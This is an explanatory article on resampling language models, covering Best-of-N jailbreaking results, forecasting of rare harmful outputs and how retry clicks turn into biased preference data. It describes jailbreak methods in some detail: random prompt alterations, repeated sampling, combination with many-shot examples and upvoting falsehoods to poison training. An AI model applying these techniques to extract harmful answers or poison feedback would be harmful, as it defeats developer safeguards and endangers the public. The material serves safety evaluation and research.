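# Resampling AI Models: Extracting Rare Harmful Outputs and Biasing Preference Data

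## How chatbots sample answers and how user choices become training data

Resampling means asking an AI language model for another answer to the same request, or to a slightly altered version of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude generate each answer partly by chance, so asking the same thing twice usually gives two different answers. Most users encounter resampling through a "regenerate" or "try again" button. Researchers who test models for safety use programs to resample, sometimes thousands of times per question.

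Resampling matters for safety because a model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply on rare occasions, so someone who asks enough times may get a harmful answer. It also matters for training because companies can log which answers users keep or discard and train later models on those choices. However, a choice between two answers is often weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

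### Drawing an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the text it has written so far. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 random draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for the ones after it.

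Temperature is the setting that controls how random each pick is. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before it computes the probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

If the first token of a refusal scores 5 points higher than the first token of a compliant answer, it is about 148 times (e^5) as likely to be chosen at temperature 1. Halving the temperature raises that ratio to about 22,000, and doubling it lowers the ratio to about 12. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

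Even greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not always produce the same answer to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each temperature. A separate model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding differences in graphics chips and to noise in the judging.

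Not all of these flips are safety failures. Answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while answers to the 15 requests about self-harm hardly changed. More randomness did not increase harm on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because some answers had become incoherent.

### Why a refusal can fail

Developers train a model to refuse by making refusals more probable and harmful answers less so. This pushes the probability of a harmful answer down without removing it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work from a standard result about models tuned to earn a high reward while a penalty keeps them close to their starting point. For the model that strikes this balance best,

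new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An exponential is never zero, so any answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to refuse or to comply in a certain way. If training gives the refusal a reward higher by 10β, that compliant answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely than the refusal. This is a large safety gain, but a user who resamples enough times could still get the compliant answer.

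Real training only approximates this ideal, and companies also add filters. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) found that the estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as filters got more computing power, then levelled off above zero.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a sampled answer that happens not to open with the usual refusal can go on to comply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the training itself, because once an answer has opened as a refusal, the rest follows from ordinary patterns of language and training has little to correct in the later tokens. Newer methods have more effect on later tokens. The staged training schedule in *Curriculum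 Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 under standard training to 9.0, on the paper's measure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often five small open-weight models with safety training still comply with harmful requests. For each of 313 plainly worded requests, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

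| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on a single answer but differ by ten points after repeated sampling. The right-hand column also shows that rare compliance varies between language models. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to more than four-fifths of the requests in 10,000 tries each.

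### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call p the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt at one request yields the output sought. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity a request's elicitation probability. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

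chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model complies with a request once in a thousand draws on average (p = 0.001), a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal. The chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 attempts, just over 50% over 693, 63% over 1,000, and 99.995% over 10,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the formula this way in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and state that it requires every attempt to have the same p and no attempt to affect another. Fresh conversations with an unchanged model come close to meeting these conditions. Retries within one conversation may not, because the model's earlier refusals may be in its context. A provider that blocks an account after ten suspicious requests limits N, and a cache that returns a stored answer to a repeated question produces no new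 draw. If attempts differ in wording, each has its own p, and the chance that all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure.

The formula also applies to only one request at a time, so using the average p of several requests gives wrong results. Suppose there are ten harmful requests, one with p = 0.01 and nine that the model never answers. The average p is 0.001, which would suggest success on 63% of the requests within 1,000 attempts each. The true figure is 10%, because only one request can succeed. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests in a test set that succeed at least once within N attempts.

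Repeated sampling also multiplies the errors of the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws per request it would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues counted could be false alarms, but probably not most of them. The same judge scored all five models, and the count for Olmo-3-7B was too low for the judge to have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

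Chatbots can give harmful answers even without an attacker. Angell and colleagues point out that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. An attacker makes many attempts at a single goal. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, repeats a harmful request with small random changes until one attempt succeeds or N attempts have been made.

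### From a retry to a training example

Suppose an ordinary user asks a chatbot for a cover letter and the model samples answer A. The user presses the regenerate (or retry) button, gets answer B, copies it and leaves. The company's log holds the request, both answers and the click. An engineer can store this as a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one labelled as preferred, in this case B, even though nobody asked the user to compare them.

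OpenAI trains ChatGPT on what people type into it unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI says that if a user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it can use the whole conversation for training even if the user has opted out. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when a user rates one of Claude's answers.

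One common use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to choices:

probability that B is preferred to A = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the user prefers B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B's reward is 1 point higher, and to 95% if it is 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then tunes the chatbot to give answers with high predicted reward. If the label "B preferred to A" was a mistake, the reward model is still trained on it as if it were a real preference.

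Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs. Write s(y) for the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training began, so that s is positive for answers that have become more likely. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [s(B) − s(A)])

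where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training makes B more likely relative to A than it was at the start. Every pair pulls with equal weight at first. Later the strongest pull comes from pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. This is efficient when the labels are right. When a label is wrong and the rest of the data points the other way, DPO presses hardest on the error.

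Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it for single answers marked good or bad, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. In its simplest form, which weights good and bad examples equally,

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [s(y) − z])

with f = 1 for a good answer and f = −1 for a bad one. The baseline z is roughly the average of s over the model's own answers, so a good answer has to gain more probability than answers in general. With KTO the engineer could mark answer A as bad on the strength of the retry alone and ignore B. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They also showed that its pull fades on examples far out of line with the current model, which may spare the model some mislabelled data and may equally make it miss hard examples that were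 labelled correctly.

### What a retry can mean

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Companies infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as retrying, leaving or accepting an answer. Written replies are harder to classify. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counts both "that's wrong" and a rephrased question as explicit cues, whereas *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats a follow-up request to label a chart's axis as an implicit sign that the first chart was inadequate.

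ChatGPT's interface in May 2023 combined the two. After a regeneration it asked whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 early users, many of them recruited because they had given feedback, and 62.9% had answered that question at some point. A bare retry carries no such answer, and the click looks the same in the log whatever the reason behind it:

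- The user was dissatisfied. The developers of the companion app Chai assumed this of every regenerated reply, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain. For these retries "B preferred to A" is a fair guess, though B may be just as bad.
- The user was curious what else the model would produce. A may have been perfectly good.
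- The user wanted variety. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes someone who asked for summer-camp themes, then for 20 more, then for 20 more again. The paper files the last message under re-attempts without feedback, yet people also ask for more of what they like.
- Something broke. In a post titled *Extend* on OpenAI's user forum, a GPT-4 user complained of having to say whether an answer was better or worse than one that had never appeared, because a server error had taken its place. A second post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, adds that "better" could refer to speed as easily as to content.
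- The user was trying to get past a refusal. Here A is the refusal and B may be the harmful answer, so a pair stored as "B preferred to A" trains the model to refuse less.

Asking people outright removes only some of this ambiguity. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied blind votes on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Sometimes the site streamed an answer word by word, and sometimes it showed a stored copy of the same text at once. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters also called the instant copies more superficial and more often incorrect.

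In each of these cases someone draws several outputs and keeps one, and the consequences depend on who chooses and why. *InfAlign* (2024) describes an adversary who draws N answers and keeps the least safe, using the same model that other people sample for useful work. Chai's software draws several replies and shows the user the one its reward model scores highest. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls only prompts and ratings, so he waits until the model produces a falsehood and then upvotes it. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001, a person who draws 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one, so the kept output is a poor guide to what the model usually produces. Keeping an output doesn't change the model unless the choice goes into a training set, where it can change the answers that everyone else draws.

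## Best-of-N jailbreaking: the 2024 experiment and its results

The experiment that gave best-of-N jailbreaking its name dates from December 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to leading chatbots of the day up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the text every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer at least once to 89% of the requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. When asked only once, in plain wording, Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests (one out of 159).

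Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages describe models from late 2024. The experiment remains useful because the researchers also tested how much of the attack's success came from repeating the request, how much from altering the text, and how much from the temperature setting.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had already used repeated sampling to jailbreak open-source models, varying decoding settings such as temperature. Hughes and colleagues describe that work as similar to their own, but Best-of-N jailbreaking puts most of the variation in the request itself, which any user can change.

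### The loop, the requests and the judge

The attack program randomly alters a harmful request, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a judge. If the judge classifies the answer as harmless, the program makes a new random alteration of the original request and tries again, up to N attempts in total. It doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later alterations. The program only needs to send requests and read answers, so it works without access to the model's internals or token probabilities. The researchers chose alterations that left the request readable to a person.

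Hughes and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. They used its direct requests, one of which asks how to make and store chlorine gas at home. They left out requests that ask for copyrighted text or depend on an accompanying document.

GPT-4o served as the judge, following HarmBench's grading instructions. To limit false alarms, the program ignored very short answers and answers that only repeated the request. The researchers then read every remaining flagged output. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as a success if it gave the user information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. They report that most of the successes were comprehensive, but a stricter standard would have produced lower figures.

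Two other choices affect the results. The researchers switched off the optional safety filter in Google's programming interface for its Gemini models, because an attacker would do the same, so the Gemini results describe the models without it. The program also stopped at the first flagged answer. If a human later rejected that flag, the request counted as a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded. This probably lowers some success rates, and Hughes and colleagues say it is why success levelled off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

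### Results on text

The table shows the attack success rate for text requests at three budgets and the cost of a run with 100 attempts per request, including fees for the judge.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
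| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

On the OpenAI and Anthropic models, more than half of the eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, compared with less than a third on the Gemini models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 49% of the requests within 100 attempts, which cost $9. Raising the success rate to 89% took 10,000 attempts and about $866.

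The later conference version, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), has the same main figures for GPT-4o and Sonnet. It adds that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Some models with extra protection did better, but none resisted the attack completely. Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content. A Llama 3 model with circuit breaking gave harmful answers to 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Cygnet, a commercial model from the security company GraySwan, combined circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. It gave harmful answers to only 5% of requests at first, but to 67% after the researchers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede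 a conversation. In 90% of the Cygnet answers that the judge flagged, the model broke off with a notice that it had been short-circuited, but often it had already given harmful information.

Attackers can also combine best-of-N jailbreaking with other methods. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. This alone worked on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues added random alterations and repeated attempts, they reached a 74% success rate in 218 attempts, compared with 6,000 attempts without the examples.

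### Images and audio

The same loop works on models that accept images or speech. For images, the researchers drew the request as text in a picture and varied its appearance. After 7,200 attempts per request, the image attack succeeded on 56% of requests for GPT-4o, 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. With the same number of attempts, the text attack succeeded on 87% of requests for GPT-4o. Image attacks did worse than text attacks on every model the researchers tested both ways.

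For audio, people read the requests aloud and the program varied the sound of the recordings. The researchers first came across the method while testing audio models, which had resisted simpler attacks. A single kind of change to the sound raised the success rate by about five percentage points at most. Random combinations of changes over 7,200 attempts reached 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71% on the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT's voice mode. Because access was limited, the GPT-4o figure covers only 74 requests. The success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was about ten points higher with speech than with text.

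### Asking again without changing anything

Each new attempt in this experiment changes the text of the request and also draws a new random answer from the model. To separate these two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those of 500 altered attempts.

Altered requests did far better than plain resampling. For text, the paper reports success rates of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it says are 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times as high. The names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost certainly swapped in that sentence, because the paper's cost table lists GPT-4o at 66% and Sonnet at 57% after 500 attempts, and GPT-4o also has the higher success rate at every other budget.

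If the multiples and percentages are printed in the same order, Sonnet gave a harmful answer to about 2.5% of the requests within 500 plain attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 7% and GPT-4o to about 19%. But it may be that only the percentages were out of order, which would put GPT-4o at about 3% and Sonnet at about 16%. Either way, at least four-fifths of the requests failed on each model.

The same gap appears in the other formats. With images of plain white text on a black background, 500 attempts produced no harmful answer from Sonnet. The researchers' comparison gives 56% for altered images on Sonnet, which must be an error, since they report only 33% after 7,200 attempts. With audio, alterations tripled the success rate on GPT-4o and raised it 4.75-fold on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

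Altering the prompt can help this much even if it does not make the average attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose that one wording in 100 gives a harmful answer half the time and the other 99 never do. The average chance per attempt is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 500 times has about a 1% chance of success, because only one wording in 100 ever works. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each of 500 attempts has a 92% chance, because 1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92. The more the chance of success varies between wordings, the more an attacker gains by changing the wording.

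### A user with only a regenerate button

A user who can only press "regenerate" is doing plain resampling by hand. On the commercial models of 2024, this was unlikely to produce a harmful answer to a firmly refused request. Since 500 plain attempts drew harmful answers from Sonnet on only 2.5% of the requests, ten or twenty presses would have drawn them on even fewer.

However, when Larsen drew 20 answers to each unaltered borderline request from four small open models, at least one answer fully complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%). For half of those 454, the expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was two or fewer.

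That result applies only to requests that had already succeeded within 20 draws, which would usually exclude a request that succeeds once in 1,000 draws. Requests for copyrighted text, which Hughes and colleagues left out, also had the highest compliance rate of any category, at 45.9%. Larsen also pooled draws from four temperatures, a setting that most chatbot users cannot change.

A few presses of the button are therefore enough for many requests that a model is unsure about, while for most of the rest even hundreds may fail. Thousands may succeed, as Angell and colleagues eventually got harmful answers to most requests from three of their five small open models with 10,000 plain draws. A program can resample that often, though few people would do so by hand. A user who also rewords the request between attempts has moved from plain resampling towards resampling with altered prompts.

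### The attack at temperature 0

Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), asking the same question again should give roughly the same answer. When Hughes and colleagues resampled unchanged prompts at this setting, the success rate stayed flat across 500 attempts on every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Best-of-N jailbreaking still works at temperature 0, because the randomness also comes from the attacker's changes to the request. Across the text models, with the full 10,000 attempts, moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered the success rate by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). A small change in the request changes the score of every possible next token, occasionally by enough that the highest-scoring answer is no longer a refusal.

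Temperature had a larger effect for audio. The researchers suspect that the audio systems filter their input heavily, which would weaken the alterations and make the results depend more on random sampling.

### A prompt that works once often fails the next time

When an altered request succeeds, the alteration may reliably disable the model's refusal, or the attacker may have been lucky with that draw. To find out which, Hughes and colleagues took altered text requests that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times. The table shows how often, on average, the same text produced a harmful answer again.

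| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These rows average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. The researchers' summary gives 32% and 47%, which do not match these averages.

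Successful prompts were most reliable on Sonnet, but even there they worked only 46% of the time at temperature 1. Plain wording worked on just one request in 159, so the successful alterations had made harmful answers much more likely, though usually not the most likely outcome. Part of the difference is due to selection, since the test included only prompts that had already worked once.

At temperature 0, most prompts either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time, which the average success rates do not show. If a prompt's highest-scoring answer is a refusal, its earlier success depended on an unlikely sample, and greedy decoding will not repeat it.

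Images gave similar results, with averages between 16% and 32% depending on the model. Audio was less reliable. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, successful recordings worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was about 2%, so a few recordings that worked often account for most of the average.

### Variance or a hidden trick

Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N jailbreaking works by adding variance to the input and exploiting the randomness of sampling. Some other jailbreaks rely on a particular phrase or format that weakens refusals across many requests. The researchers looked for one in their successful attempts and did not find it.

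The most detailed evidence comes from audio, where an alteration is a set of numbers and is easy to reuse. The researchers applied the same 480 alterations to every request, and no single alteration worked on more than 4% of requests to either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tried to build a universal alteration, first by stacking the most promising changes by hand and then with search algorithms. The best hand-built one worked on 5% of requests to Flash and 8% to Pro. The searches found combinations that did well on the requests used to select them but failed on new ones.

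Small changes to a successful recording also made it less likely to work again. Adding a spoken "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end cut the repeat success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash from about 15% to 2.5%. Remaking a recording with slightly different values in the sound file lowered the rate to about 10%, even though it sounded identical. An attacker who tried to improve a working prompt step by step would probably make it worse, which may be why blind repetition works so well by comparison.

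Successful alterations were hard to tell from unsuccessful ones. The researchers found no link between the kind of alteration and the topic of the request. They trained classifiers to predict success from the alteration and the original recording, and the best scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Text models shown lists of prompts that had and had not worked did not identify a difference either.

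This evidence is stronger against a simple trick than against other explanations. Altered requests may also succeed more often on average because they look unlike the examples that developers use in safety training. The researchers suggest something similar for audio, where successful alterations tended to cluster. One of their tests does point to variance. When they used the same audio alteration for every attempt, the success rate still rose with more attempts, but much more slowly than with fresh alterations.

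Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the luck of the wording from the luck of the draw. The experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each harmful request, Biroli typically drew 100 alterations and then 300 answers to each altered version. Most of the alterations were numerical noise in the model's internal representation of the request, though a smaller test with altered characters gave the same pattern. Biroli then fitted the formula

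chance that one answer is harmful = exp(−α − η / T)

with the result capped at 1. Here T is the temperature, α measures a resistance that belongs to the request, and η a further resistance that changes with each alteration. Drawing more answers to the same text leaves both α and η as they are. Only a new alteration can bring a lower η.

Models differ in whether α or η protects them more. For a typical request to Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted α is 0.47 and the average η is about 7. A lucky alteration with η close to zero would raise the chance of a harmful answer to about 63% per draw, but most alterations leave it far lower. For Gemma-2-9B, α is 2.68 and η averages only 0.4, so even the luckiest alteration gives about 7%. Changing the wording therefore matters much more on Llama. These numbers depend on the judge. In a human check of one Qwen model, only 14% of the answers that Biroli's main judge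 flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, the fitted resistances rose, but the formula still described the results well.

Biroli also reports evidence that the attack depends only partly on chance. A model's internal state after it had read an altered request, but before it had written a word, predicted about 69% of the variation in success between alterations of the same request, so an alteration's effect is partly fixed before the model answers. An attacker who sees only the answers cannot know this effect in advance and has to keep trying.

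### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that one simple curve describes how the success rate grows with the number of attempts:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, and b sets how fast that share shrinks. The values of b were similar for many models, while those of a varied considerably.

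For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve drawn through the success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. The curve gives a success rate of 62.5% at 1,000 attempts, close to the measured 62.7%. The success rate grows slowly because requests differ so widely in how hard they are to jailbreak.

The requests that took the most attempts were largely the same across models. When the researchers ranked requests by number of attempts, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. Two runs on the same model agreed only slightly better, at about 0.8. The model with circuit breaking was the exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against different requests than ordinary safety training does.

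The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average across models and formats, and tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak. One cause was that the researchers' simulation of repeated runs assumed that any request that had failed in all 1,000 attempts would never succeed. Giving those requests a small chance of success cut the error for Sonnet on text from 3.3 points to 0.9, but overestimated the success rate of image attacks on Sonnet by 32 points.

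Hughes and colleagues suggest that, if these trends continue, the attack might eventually succeed on any request. The curve is weak evidence for that, because its formula approaches 100% as N grows regardless of the data. After 10,000 attempts, the attack had still failed on 22% of the requests to Sonnet. Extending the curve to 100,000 attempts gives a success rate of about 88% for Sonnet, if b stays the same.

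Biroli disputes that it does. On Biroli's small open models, the exponent for the share of requests still unbroken kept rising with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. At high success rates, this share is nearly the same as the quantity discussed above.

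## Predicting how often rare harmful outputs appear from small tests

Sending every request in a test set 10,000 times is slow and expensive, and a developer must repeat it for each new model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict the result from a much smaller test, such as 100 attempts per request. The obvious extrapolation is very inaccurate because requests differ so much in how often they produce harmful outputs.

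### Why a test set follows a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues ask why the success rate over a whole test set rises far more slowly with repeated attempts than the success rate for a single request. The test-set rate roughly follows the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted. For a single request, however, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially as N grows. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

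The distribution of p across requests explains this. Call a request broken once an attempt at it has succeeded. The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over the test set. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so requests with p far below 1/N are almost certainly unbroken, and those with p far above 1/N are almost certainly broken. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.

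Suppose half of the requests have p below 1 in 100, a quarter have p below 1 in 1,000, and an eighth have p below 1 in 10,000. Then about half remain unbroken after 100 attempts, about a quarter after 1,000, and about an eighth after 10,000. The chance that any one request remains unbroken still falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the share of requests that remain unbroken. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, close to the 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

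Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Let the density of requests at p be the share of requests per unit of p. If, near p = 0,

density ≈ C × p^(b − 1)

then, for large N,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The converse of the theorem also holds under mild technical conditions, so a power law with exponent b can only come from a density of this form. If b is less than 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches 0. The smaller b is, the more requests have p near zero and the more slowly the success rate rises.

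The data fit this account. When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the best-of-N attempts request by request, each request followed its own exponential. They found the same pattern in repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The one exception to the power law was Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there was no large group of requests with near-zero success rates to slow the rise.

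A small test can't measure p for the hardest requests. In 100 attempts, a request with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.00001 will probably both have no successes. But we can still count the requests that had none. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution of p that puts the right share of requests in this unmeasurable range, then calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted directly to the success rates.

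### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Near zero this behaves like p^(α − 1), so α plays the part of the exponent b. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives, for large N,

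ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), so a larger α means that risk grows faster. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the term in square brackets is about 1.69, and the average p is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. The table compares a test set with these values to one in which every request has that average p.

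| Attempts | p varies as Beta(0.4, 4) | Every request has p = 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

These figures come from the exact average. The shorter formula above gives a meaningless negative number at one attempt, gives 73% at 100, and agrees with the table at 1,000 and 10,000. A tester who made one attempt per request would see the same 9% in both test sets. But in the first set, 12% of requests have p below 1 in 1,000, and they account for most of the failures that remain after 1,000 attempts.

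To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that Feng and colleagues prefer also uses the success rate measured at n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

The naive alternative treats each request's observed success rate as its true p. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as permanently safe. The simulations of Hughes and colleagues had the same flaw.

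Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used a random 100 of those attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the naive method's by 12.04. When they attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with random text alterations and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the naive method 77.2%.

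The number of requests matters as well as the number of attempts. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, making ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the steadiest estimate of α. Halving the real test set to 80 requests raised the average error only to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one combination, it predicted that the success rate would reach 95% after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. The paper's other two predictions were off by 12% and 19%. In the worked example, the success rate reaches 95% after about 6,600 attempts but takes about 370,000 to reach 99%, so the number of attempts depends heavily on the target success rate.

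The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and it passed statistical tests of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. One was marginal and two failed, mainly because too many requests had p close to 0 or 1. The forecasts for the two failures were still within 2.3 points of the truth, but the forecast for the marginal case was 6 points too low, the largest error.

The formula also always approaches 100% as attempts increase, because a Beta distribution has no requests with p exactly zero. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true success rate levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version that adds a parameter for the share of unbreakable requests. But 100 attempts give little evidence about that share, since a request with p = 0 would usually look the same as one with p = 0.0001.

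### When two attacks swap places

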